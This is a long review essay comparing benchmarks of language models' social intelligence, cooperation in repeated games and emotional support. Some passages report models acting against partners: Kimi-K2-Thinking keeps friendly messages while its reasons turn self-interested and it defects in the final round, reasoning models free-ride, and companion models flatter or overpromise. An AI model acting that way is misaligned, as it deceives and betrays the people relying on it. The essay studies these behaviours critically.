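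Wang and colleagues repeat the critiques' claim that models understand social situations better than they act in them. They point out that six of the ten most frequent dimensions concern behaviour. But 60 of the full 100 dimensions concern behaviour, so we would expect six in the top ten even if no category stood out. This count therefore does little to support the claim, though it may still be right, and Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and action.

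The cost of human judges would matter less if models could replace them. On 152 comparisons that experts had checked, individual annotators picked the expert label 84% of the time, while the best of four model judges did so 45% of the time. A model judge seemed to do better in SocialGym, where its ratings on SOTOPIA's scales ranked the ten models almost exactly as Elo did (a correlation of 0.98), but it could read in the transcript who had won. Model judges may do well when the rules have already settled the outcome and badly when people's opinions are the only standard, as is usual in tests of emotional skill.

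The two benchmarks also appear to disagree about how closely social intelligence tracks general ability. Wang and colleagues call social intelligence largely independent of problem-solving, because some models that match others on science and coding fall well behind them in Social Arena. SocialGym's ratings, however, correlated strongly with an exam. The choice of models can explain much of this disagreement. General ability dominates when models vary widely in size, but other differences are easier to see when all the models are fairly strong. Wang and colleagues give examples but don't report a correlation with the exams, so the extent of the independence is uncertain.

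### Talk, prediction and action

In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) studied what makes a model successful in such games. In each round of their arena, COMPACT, the players exchange messages in pairs, privately predict what the others will do, and then act. Eight models, from 24 billion to a trillion parameters, played 928 matches of five games with two to five players. One game is a version of the tragedy of the commons, where a shared resource lasts only if the players restrain themselves, so cooperation has to continue from round to round.

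COMPACT partly avoids the problem with counting wins. Besides comparing players in the same match, Shoresh and colleagues compare the scores of two models that played the same game in separate matches against identical opponents. A model that wrecks cooperation may score the same as everyone else in its match, but it will score lower than a model that worked well with the same partners. SocialGym could adopt this simple improvement without making any game longer.

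GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 3 the lowest, 1420, but Mistral Small 3 still beat GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. A single rating per model predicted the winner of a comparison with an accuracy score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the ratings separately for each game raised this only to 0.69. Rankings were more consistent across games than in SocialGym, perhaps because all five games mix cooperation with competition and include talk. When the researchers removed the talk, the differences between models mostly disappeared.

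They then replaced the models' identities with measures of their conduct in each match, which raised the score to 0.75, and to 0.82 when the weights on those measures could differ between games. Influence over others and being easy for others to predict mattered most. Skill at predicting others, which is how COMPACT measures theory of mind, was among the least important. This counts against reading SocialGym's 0.90 as proof that theory of mind wins games. Being predictable may also matter in longer relationships, where people tend to rely on partners whose behaviour they can anticipate.

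However, these measures come from the same match as the result, so they help explain a win afterward but do not predict the next one. To score influence, a model judge read both the conversation and the decisions that followed. A second judge gave exactly the same score on the 0-to-3 scale just over half the time, and no human checked either judge's scores.

Shoresh and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour is recognisable from one game to another. Profiles of the same model in different games had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with about −0.05 for profiles of different models in the same game. So a model does have something like a character that persists across games, which modestly supports the hope that short tests can predict later conduct. But with a correlation of only 0.27 between short games, a model could still behave quite differently over months.

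Shoresh and colleagues consider the closest earlier work to be the Concordia contest, which Chandler Smith, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues wrote up in 2025. It tested whether language-model agents' ability to cooperate generalized to varied situations where interests partly conflict. Shoresh and colleagues note that the contest looked only at cooperation and explained its results using subjective labels for what each game demanded, instead of measuring what the agents did. Its narrower aim is an advantage for studying lasting cooperation, since an agent cannot do well simply by outscoring its partner.

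### Stories with consequences

SocialEval, by Jinfeng Zhou, Yuxuan Chen and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing what happens later. Its 153 hand-written scripts branch like a choose-your-own-adventure book, with an average of 6.5 linked episodes on the way to an ending. In one, three bullies corner Ming Qin, a boy who has just started middle school, and demand money. If he defies them, they beat him and take it anyway. If he hands it over, he gets away for the moment and can then ask a teacher for help, talk to his father about moving, or gather friends for revenge. The model plays Ming Qin and chooses a line at each turning point. Its score is the share of stories in which it reaches the protagonist's goal.

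A second part of the benchmark has 2,493 multiple-choice questions on 32 interpersonal abilities, such as persuasion or managing anger. Nineteen models scored lower than a group of 20 graduate students on both parts. The models also tended to choose kind and positive behaviour even where it led to failure.

That preference is hard to interpret. An assistant that gives way to everyone will serve its user badly, but kindness that leads to a worse outcome in one story might build goodwill over a longer acquaintance. SocialEval cannot settle the matter, because the bullies and the teacher respond to how the model treats them only in ways scripted in advance. The format does show that a test can make early choices matter later without running for weeks, provided that the scripted consequences are realistic.

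### Games compared with question tests

Even short interactive games would be an improvement on exams if they measured social skill better. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared exams and games on eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The exams were MMLU and BBH, two large collections of questions. The games included several versions of Wordle and Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. They correlated both sets of results with the models' scores on tests of separate mental abilities.

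Reasoning scores correlated with results on both exams and games. Scores for theory of mind and emotional intelligence correlated more strongly with game results than with exam results, and for emotional intelligence only the correlation with games was statistically significant. Two models of about 70 billion parameters had nearly the same exam results but differed more on the games.

Momentè and colleagues call the link with social and emotional skills speculative, for good reason. With eight models, two nearly equal correlations can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The emotional intelligence test is itself a short exercise, in which a model reads a dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. Guessing a five-letter word is also very different from comforting someone. The study gives some support for using interactive tests rather than exams,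 but its games are neither longer nor more personal than the others described here.

The formats differ most in who scores them and least in what carries over from one session to the next:

| Test | Length | Partner | Scoring | Carried over between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA | One scene | Another model in a role | Model judge or people, on seven scales | Nothing |
| SocialGym | 1 to 12 rounds, or until enough players are out | One to five other players | Game rules, then Elo | Nothing in the tournament |
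| Social Arena | One reply of 1 to 3 sentences | None; a written scene | People compare two replies, then Elo | Nothing |
| COMPACT | Rounds of talk, prediction and action | One to four other models | Game rules, then Elo; partly a model judge for conduct | Nothing |
| SocialEval | About 6.5 linked episodes | Scripted characters | Ending reached; multiple choice | Only the written plot, within one story |
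| Word games in Momentè and colleagues | One game | Usually another player | Game rules | Nothing |

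## Experiments that make cooperation last longer

Developers learn almost nothing from public leaderboards about how models treat a partner. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for tests involving several agents among the hundreds of benchmarks that sites such as Artificial Analysis tracked in April 2026. They found two, Vending-Bench and a group of knowledge tests on finance. Researchers have run longer experiments, though, and these can show whether the models that cooperate best in a brief game still do so when the game goes on, when the players remember more, or when their partners change.

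### From one round to ten

M3-BENCH offers the simplest comparison, since it contains both one-shot and repeated games. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games across four levels. Level 1 has six single-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Level 2 has six repeated games, in which players can also default on a loan, shirk on a contract or file a false insurance claim. The higher levels add groups, hidden roles and private information. Each agent gets separate scores for its actions, its stated reasons and its messages to other players.

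On the score for actions, GPT-5.1 averaged 93.0 in the one-shot games and 89.0 in the repeated ones. Mistral Large 3 came last in both, with 81.8 and 77.8, and the nine other models kept nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the two sets of games, calculated from the published averages, is 0.93, which counts against the critics' claim that short tests predict little. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma lasts only ten rounds here, and the score for actions mixes cooperation with payoffs and other measures that differ from game to game, so a capable model can keep its rank without cooperating reliably.

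Xie and colleagues describe one such case, a ten-round match in which Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. A model judge scored the self-interest in Kimi's stated reasons for its moves at 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi's messages stayed fairly friendly, but the commitments in them grew weaker. Kimi's moves alone gave no sign of this change until the last round. Both players knew which round was last, so the match is weak evidence of how Kimi would treat a partner in a game with no known end.

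Considering the models' reasons as well as their actions also changes the rankings little. When Xie and colleagues ranked the models on actions alone, the top three stayed the same, and the whole ranking agreed closely with the full one (0.85 on Kendall's scale, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reading a model's reasons still helps to explain its conduct.

### The memory curse

In a ten-round game, a player can look back on at most nine earlier rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested longer records in *The Memory Curse*. They had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with two or three copies of the same model in each game. In the prompt, they told every player that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should maximise its points over the long run. Within each game, they varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

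Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In a third, a player invests money with someone who may not share the returns. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player therefore does best by going just below the other, and two players who reason this way end up at the lowest price allowed.

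Players who could see no past rounds mostly defected in the public goods and investment games. Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but cooperation tended to fall again as the record grew longer. This fall, the memory curse, occurred in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in two of the games when players could see the last 2 or the last 80 rounds.

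| Model | Public goods, 2 visible | Public goods, 80 visible | Traveller's dilemma, 2 visible | Traveller's dilemma, 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.2 | 97.9 | 88.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6 | 45.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4 | 4.0 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 50.3 | 25.2 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0 | 53.0 | 70.3 | 35.3 |
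| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5 | 5.2 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B ranked fourth with two rounds visible and last with 80. In this game and one other, the rank correlation between the two lengths was only about 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ranking did not change. Five models cooperated every time at both lengths, and their lead over GPT-OSS-20B grew from 8 percentage points to 79.

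With only seven models and three runs per setting, some of the results may be due to chance. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the traveller's dilemma with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which means that its copies cooperated almost throughout in some runs and hardly ever in others. The figure of 18 also makes the curse look more uniform than it is, because it includes cases like Mistral-7B in the investment game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8% with two rounds visible to 34.8% with 80.

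A very long prompt can confuse a model regardless of content, so Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether length alone was reducing cooperation. In the investment game with 80 rounds visible, they replaced all but the last two rounds of the record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt still covered 80 rounds, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The harm therefore comes from what the record contains. A single defection stays visible for 80 rounds instead of two, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

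Forgetting has some of the same effect on cooperation as forgiving. When a player who could see 80 rounds met one who could see two, the player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. In groups of three, a lone player with a short memory kept cooperating more than its two partners with longer memories.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on future-focused reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose in all four games, including from 34.8% to 100% in the investment game, which was not used in training. However, 98% of the reasoning samples in that style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. Copies of a model that always cooperates get perfect scores when they play each other, so only a test against a partner that tries to exploit the model could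 reveal this.

### How training changes the curse

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it on demonstrations of good answers, and then on people's preferences or on rewards. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these three stages in seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

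In the six games with two choices per player, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations and 10.9 points after the final stage. Cooperation fell with the longer record in every family at both later stages, but rose in the base versions of five of the seven. Most of the extra decline was already present after the demonstrations, but with only seven families, the 95% interval for that extra decline runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points and barely excludes zero.

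The base models' steadiness is not necessarily a good sign, because they may respond as little to the record as they do to the stakes. In one game, where a player can pay to benefit two others, base models paid 54.3% of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. Some base models did respond to the record, however, and two of them lost 6 to 8 points when it was longer.

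*COOPSHIFT* also tests whether a single decision predicts repeated play. Liu, Du and colleagues compared the final version of each model with the version trained only on demonstrations. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone but gives up some of their own payoff, the final version cooperated 2.7 points more in a single decision and 7.3 points less over 200 rounds. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven families. A developer who tested only single decisions would have concluded that the last stage of training made the models slightly more cooperative.

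The shift is well supported, but families varied so much that neither the 2.7 nor the 7.3 is clearly different from zero. The public goods game shows a similar reversal, from 8.6 points more to 0.8 points less, but that shift could be due to chance. So there is good evidence that one-shot and repeated play can give different results, and weaker evidence that a one-shot test would pick the wrong version.

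Some of the choices also depended little on whether another round would follow. The researchers gave models the same invented history and said either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with a probability of 99%. Telling models to expect another round raised restraint by 15 points in a resource-sharing game but barely changed contributions to a public pot (73.2%, compared with 73.7% in the last round). In a separate test with real records, seeing earlier rounds lowered contributions even when the prompt called the round final, by 16 points after demonstrations and 12 after the final stage, with wide variation between model families. Keeping one's money always pays more in a final round, whatever the others did before, so the models seem to have been reacting to past treatment rather than working out consequences.

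### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that such models can cooperate less than models that answer directly. Tewolde and colleagues cite this finding, along with another on public goods games, as evidence that the current way of training reasoning models leads them to free-ride.

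The memory-curse experiments gave a similar result. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its move, but only 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that listing past defections makes it easier for a model to justify retaliation. The contrast is extreme because they compared each model on the game that strained it most, but removing the reasoning step generally reduced the curse.

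In CoopEval, all six models always defected in single-round versions of four dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned. They would all look equally uncooperative in a one-round test, but several cooperated when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules so that cooperating could benefit them. Most of the reasons the models gave, even for cooperating, were at least partly selfish.

Reasoning also does not clearly make models act worse in the repeated games of M3-BENCH. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's action score rose from 84.2 to 86.7, while Gemini 3's fell from 86.8 to 85.7. Communication scores dropped more sharply, by 11 points for DeepSeek and 8 for Gemini. Xie and colleagues call this pattern overthinking and undercommunicating. The drop in communication could matter more to a human partner than a small difference in payoffs, since a person has to rely on what the model tells them.

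Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, identified a specific fault by reading how Qwen3-8B reasoned in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The model wrote p for the chance that its partner would cooperate and compared two expected scores:

- cooperating earns 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p;
- defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1.

The second is larger for every p, so the model defected. The algebra is right for one round, but it leaves out that defecting now lowers p in later rounds.

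The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game. They measured reciprocity as the rate of cooperation with generous partners minus the rate with exploitative ones. It rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B but hardly changed (from −0.12 to −0.10) for Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason at length. One of the paper's tables makes the effect look larger because it compares Qwen3-8B's 0.80 with a baseline of 0.29, which is an average over three reasoning models.

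*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) offers a theoretical version of the same idea. Kang ran Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five repeated games, using three ways of choosing moves. The first was the plain model. The second predicted the partner's next move and chose the best reply to it. The third guessed the partner's whole strategy, worked out how different plans would fare against it, and picked the best one. Kang's theory predicts that looking one move ahead is enough to settle into an equilibrium of the one-round game, but that only the third method can sustain cooperation that depends on future rounds. The simulations confirmed this.

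The choice of score matters here because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A test that only checks whether the players have reached equilibrium would give a perfect score to a pair that never cooperates, and would hide the failure of the two simpler methods.

Kang also proves that agents who learn and plan in this way eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. This guarantees stable behavior but not cooperation, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the strategy its partner actually follows, which is reasonable for a game with two moves but much harder to satisfy when the partner is a person whose wishes are still forming.

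Reasoning that stops at the current round lowers cooperation, while reasoning that takes account of the partner's later responses can support it. The remaining dispute is over how to get models to reason the second way reliably. One sentence was enough for Qwen3-8B, but the memory-curse prompts also told the models to maximise long-run points, in games very likely to continue, and writing out their reasoning still made most of them less cooperative. A one-shot test cannot distinguish the two kinds of reasoning, because both lead to defection when there are no later rounds.

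### Partners who exploit and partners who change

In SODE, five small open models each played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripts. Each script cooperated with a fixed probability that depended on both players' last moves. The harshest script always defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time if both players had just cooperated, 54% of the time if it had defected while the model cooperated, and never if the model had defected. The two generous scripts always cooperated after the model cooperated and sometimes cooperated after it defected.

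Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model distinguished clearly between generous and exploitative partners, and their games with the exploiters ended near mutual defection. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B barely distinguished between the two, and Llama cooperated slightly more with the exploiters. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and treat it as a weakness, one that an average rate of cooperation would have hidden.

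By the game's scoring, however, compliance was the better choice. Against the harshest script, a player who always cooperates gets cooperation back about 64% of the time in the long run and earns about 1.9 points per round, while a player who always defects earns 1. The script earns about 3.7 points per round from the compliant player, and many people would refuse such terms as unfair. But the prompt asked the models to maximise their own total. Refusing is worth the lost points when it leads the other side to behave better, and a script never changes its rule. Tests with scripted partners therefore cannot show whether a model's retaliation would repair a relationship or end it.

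SODE also had models switch partners. In groups of five, copies of the same model played ten-round matches without knowing whom they faced. In some groups, the prompt told two of the five to be patient and forgiving. The other three then cooperated about 9 percentage points more often if they were reasoning models, and about 10 points less often if they were not. Only the result for reasoning models resembles Mao and colleagues' earlier finding that patient people kept cooperation from collapsing.

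In one-round meetings with strangers, reasoning models cooperated with partners of good reputation 53 points more often than with partners of bad reputation. The gap was 37 points for the other models. With no information about the stranger, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the other models 20%. This goes against the idea that reasoning makes models selfish, but the comparison rests on only ten trials.

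Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of making cooperation pay:

- In repetition, the same players meet again and remember what each other did.
- In reputation, players meet new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before.
- A mediator is a third party to whom players can hand over their decision, knowing in advance what it will do.
- A contract lets players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

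In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players sign a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Each player is then better off cooperating whatever the other does, even in a single round. A mediator can have a similar effect if it cooperates for both players when both let it decide for them, and defects for a player when only that player does.

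Contracts and mediators worked best, while the cooperation that came from repeated play deteriorated drastically when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, and cooperation rose across all these arrangements taken together. These findings are useful to anyone designing a market of software agents. They are less encouraging about lasting relationships, because the methods that worked best need the least trust, and someone who confides in a companion cannot impose a fine for being let down. The result for changing partners also implies that a model's good record with one steady partner is a poor guide to its conduct among many.

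### Chained scenes and the passage of time

Unlike games with fixed payoffs, the chains of 40 role-played scenes in LIFELONG-SOTOPIA can partly show whether a model uses what it has learned about someone. Goel and Zhu first gave each character the full transcripts of its earlier scenes. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1 all became less believable and less successful at reaching their goals as the chain went on. GPT-4o declined most, and its believability dropped steeply over the first few scenes. The models confused their own character with the other one and pursued goals from earlier scenes. Human players, each paired with a model, kept high scores throughout.

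The researchers then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words, covering what had happened, which bargaining techniques had worked and what the character had learned about the other person. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 stayed close to perfect scores throughout, and Llama-3.1's scores declined much less. If the study had ended there, testing models on a long chain of scenes would have led to much the same conclusion as testing them on a single scene.

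But most of the scenes did not depend on one another, so a character could do well in them without remembering anything. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five scenes by hand that required knowledge from earlier ones, and added them to the end of the chain. The models stayed believable, but their goal scores fell sharply as soon as these scenes began, while the human players' scores held up. This strongly supports the critics, because the same models with the same summaries had looked nearly flawless until the tasks required memory. However, the evidence comes from only five scenes and from 2024 models. The drop also came from the content of the scenes rather than their number, so a tester might find the same weakness with a chain of three or four.

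Luo (2026), in *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model took part in tasks such as arranging a team lunch or a birthday party on a tight budget, with characters who had their own preferences. Luo turned records of these interactions into training data, then tested the trained model on eight scenarios in three cycles. The first cycle used only easy scenarios, the second added harder ones and the third added the hardest. The trained model passed 29 of 45 episodes, while the untrained one passed 17 and Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, passed 27.

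Luo also reports that the trained model forgot nothing, since it passed 83% of the easy episodes in every cycle, which implies five out of six each time. The untrained model's results on the same easy scenarios rose from 0% to 33% to 50% without any training in between, so chance alone can produce large swings in samples this small. Luo acknowledges that scoring the trained model all at once gives the same totals as the three cycles. The longer schedule could therefore only add evidence about retention, and six easy episodes per cycle are too few to provide it.

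In all of these interactions, the rounds follow one another with nothing happening in between. Two copies of a model can play 500 rounds with no cooling-off period after a betrayal, no other account of what happened and no change in what each needs from the other. Most of the partners are models or scripts. In the memory-curse and *COOPSHIFT* games, they are usually copies of the model under test, so a tendency to hold grudges affects both sides and may look worse than it would with a person who apologises. It could also look better, because a copy shares the model's habits, while a person might tire of them.

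## Tests of emotional skill and companionship

Games can test whether a model keeps an agreement, but they don't include anyone for it to comfort. Early tests of emotional skill described a person in distress in only a few lines of a multiple-choice question. EmoBench (Sabour and colleagues, 2024) is typical. Liu and colleagues, who made CompanionBench, object that such questions miss how a relationship develops from one conversational turn to the next.

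### What a correct answer shows

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso probably feels from a list that includes joy, regret and relief. In another, a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options range from hearing him out at the risk of being late to telling him the meeting is too important.

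The models averaged 81% on the five tests, against 56% for the people in the original studies. The items of three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Memory probably does not explain the whole result, because the models' lead was even larger (86% against 56%) on a test with copyrighted items. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard overall as the originals.

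A high score therefore shows that a model knows which feelings usually go with which situations and which responses experts or psychological theories recommend, but not that it would respond that way without a list to choose from. The crying colleague never answers, so the test cannot measure whether the recommended response helped him. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous, and that researchers still need to study how well models use what a person has told them earlier. But they suggest that AI systems can perform at their best in every interaction, while people have moods and get tired. Their evidence is that models do well on tests, which do not measure how well models perform late in a difficult conversation.

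EQ-Bench began in a similar way. Paech (2023) used 60 questions to have models predict how strongly characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. The scores correlated at 0.97 with those on MMLU, the general exam, so they added almost nothing to what a developer would already know from it.

The current version, EQ-Bench 3, uses role-play instead. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, it has 45 scenarios, most with prewritten prompts over three turns. In these, the user's second message is the same however the model answered the first. A Claude model from early 2025 compares pairs of transcripts on eight criteria, including insight and whether the model validated or challenged the user as the scene required. The official EQ-Bench page also shows ratings for warmth, compliance and moralising. These do not count towards the Elo score, although the judge may still favour a friendly tone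 when comparing transcripts.

### A user who stops confiding

CompanionBench replaces the prewritten user with one who reacts to the model's replies. Liu and colleagues designed it to distinguish warmth, a friendly and caring tone, from useful support, which is whatever helps a particular person with a particular problem. The two often go together, but a kind phrase can dismiss someone's fear, and sometimes a person needs gentle disagreement more than agreement.

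The simulated users are based on three ideas from psychology. Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory, from 1973, describes relationships as deepening in layers. People first talk about low-risk topics, and reveal private fears only once they expect a good reception. In Sidney Jourard's work on reciprocity, when one person opens up, the other tends to do so too. Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran studied ruptures in psychotherapy, which are strains in the bond between therapist and client. A client may complain openly or go quiet, so the therapist has to notice that something is wrong before repairing it, for example by acknowledging a mistake and changing course.

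These theories describe relationships between people, and reciprocity is the hardest part to apply to an AI assistant. An assistant has no private life to disclose in return, and inventing a childhood to seem open would deceive the user.

Each of the 500 simulated users has a hidden file that lists what the user could reveal at three depths (surface, middle and core) and what a companion must do to earn each disclosure. It also lists the user's "anti-goals", the kinds of treatment that make them withdraw. The model under test sees only the user's age and gender and a summary of any earlier conversations. If the model shows real understanding, a gate opens and the user can say more. If it judges, lectures or rushes the user, the gate closes, and the user regains trust more slowly than they lost it.

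The woman who is terrified of getting married shows how this works. Her file starts with a practical account of how she chose her fiancé. Below that is a conviction that the costs of having children fall unfairly on women, and deeper still a fear that marriage will take away control of her life. Her anti-goal is hearing that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. To illustrate the gate, Liu and colleagues wrote three possible replies to her opening confession:

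- One reply sympathises with how much she is carrying so close to the wedding and offers company. It is kind but would suit almost anyone. She says it has been on her mind for months, and the gate stays where it was.
- Another says that her fear makes sense, because marriage looks to her like handing over her own say. She confides her fear of losing control, and the gate opens.
- The warmest reply calls her sweetheart, assures her that all will be well, and asks whether she has tried talking to him. She answers "mm", and the gate closes.

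The warmest reply fails because it tells her there is nothing to be afraid of and suggests a solution before she has explained the problem. Her "mm" is a small, quiet rupture, and a test that rated only tone could easily give the warm reply that caused it the highest mark. The successful reply is risky, though, because it names a fear she has not yet mentioned. A bride mainly worried about her in-laws might have felt misunderstood.

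To make the simulated users sound real, Liu and colleagues trained the simulator on hundreds of thousands of messages from real conversations with AI. Only about 2% of the AI's replies in these conversations were good, so the researchers added artificial conversations in which users open up when treated well or withdraw when treated badly. Much of what the simulator learned about how people come to trust a companion therefore came from artificial conversations.

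### How the judges score a conversation

Each conversation runs for 20 turns. Judge models then rate up to ten capabilities from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the 28 models' lowest and highest average scores in English, as rated by the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Capability | What earns a high score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Naming the specific feeling, including one the user only implies | 5.05–8.75 |
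| Emotion understanding | Grasping why the feeling arose | 4.26–8.61 |
| Emotional validation | Accepting the feeling in terms of the user's own details | 4.15–8.74 |
| Emotion regulation | Offering a way to cope that suits the user's state | 3.85–7.36 |
| Holding ambiguity | Staying with uncertainty without rushing to a solution | 3.08–8.75 |
| Selfobject responsiveness | Giving the kind of recognition the user seeks, such as admiration or fellow feeling | 3.82–8.38 |
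| Positive resonance | Taking a real interest in good news | 5.35–8.29 |
| Calibrated challenge | Questioning a harsh self-judgement after acknowledging the feeling | 3.59–7.96 |
| Relational continuity | Recalling earlier conversations without seeming intrusive | 4.34–8.33 |
| Boundary and safety | Avoiding diagnoses and false promises, and pointing to help in a crisis | 7.56–9.47 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 also act as judges, which can make the scores unfair. GPT-5.1 favoured OpenAI's models by about 0.2 points in English. The usual remedy is to ignore a judge's marks for models from its own company, but this can also skew the comparison because some judges are stricter than others. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strictest, so leaving out its marks for itself raised its average to 8.43. That put it above GPT-5.5, whose average of 8.30 still included Claude's marks.

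Liu and colleagues therefore kept all the marks and fitted the model

score = θᵢ + βⱼ + error,

where θᵢ is the quality of model i and βⱼ is how generously judge j marks. With the generosity removed, GPT-5.5 scored 8.27 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.24.

A second measure, applied after the gate, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to label each reply as advancing, neutral or violating, and how deeply the user is confiding. Fixed rules then determine how much of that disclosure the model had earned.

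### Results for 28 models

Each model talked with all 500 users in English and in Chinese. In English, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 (8.21) were too close to separate. GPT-4o scored 5.83, and a Doubao model built for role-play came last with 4.28. Two other role-play models placed 24th and 26th, so skill at staying in character poorly predicts skill at giving support. The models ranked almost identically in the two languages, with a correlation of 0.95.

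No model came close, on average, to eliciting the deepest disclosures. On a scale where 0 is surface, 1 is middle and 2 is core, the models' averages for the deepest point of a conversation ranged from 0.96 to 1.43.

A model's overall rating correlated strongly with how often its replies earned an advance (0.94 in Chinese, 0.95 in English), but only weakly with the depth of disclosure it earned (0.25 in Chinese, 0.33 in English). The strong correlation suggests that the ratings reflect more than pleasant phrasing, because highly rated models also did more of what the users' hidden files call for. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the replies and also supplied many of the ratings, so the two measures are not independent.

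The low correlation matters because depth reflects what the user did, which makes it the closest thing in the benchmark to an outcome. The ratings reflect judges' opinions of the model. A developer who chooses the model with the highest overall rating may not get the one that users confide in most. Qwen3.7-max, for example, came eighth in Chinese but drew out the deepest disclosures of all 28 models.

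Depth is a crude measure, however. It records only the deepest point, so one good reply can count as much as ten. All but one of the English averages fall between 1.16 and 1.33, which leaves little variation to explain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.25 among 28 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.57.

More disclosure is not always better. With general ability held constant, models that were better at holding ambiguity drew more disclosure from users (a correlation of 0.58 in English), while models that were better at challenging users drew less (−0.54). Training models to maximise disclosure might therefore make them less likely to disagree with users.

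Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is text-only, covers a single session, and uses a written summary in place of any shared history. They have no scores from ordinary people or counsellors, so we don't know whether a good friend would reach the core in 20 turns. A gate that closes at turn 15 leaves little time for a slow repair, so the test probably measures how well a model avoids ruptures more than how well it repairs them. They also haven't checked the ratings against expert judgement or other tests of emotional intelligence.

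### Separating warmth from sycophancy

Besides giving ten ratings, the judges record 18 kinds of fault at three levels of severity. Empty encouragement and forced cheerfulness make up 84% of the faults at the middle level. Overpromising makes up 99% of the faults at the most severe level, but some of these overpromises are mild. In one conversation, a user worries that they avoided the mirror that morning, and the model says it is happy to just sit with them in the discomfort. The judge praises the model for holding uncertainty but also records the same phrase as an overpromise.

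The penalties can be large. Subtracting them lowers Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.780 to 0.548 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main ranking excludes the penalties, but including them would change it only moderately. The rank correlation between the main English ranking and the scores after penalties, calculated from the published tables, is 0.93. Gemma 4 would rise the most, from 14th to 6th.

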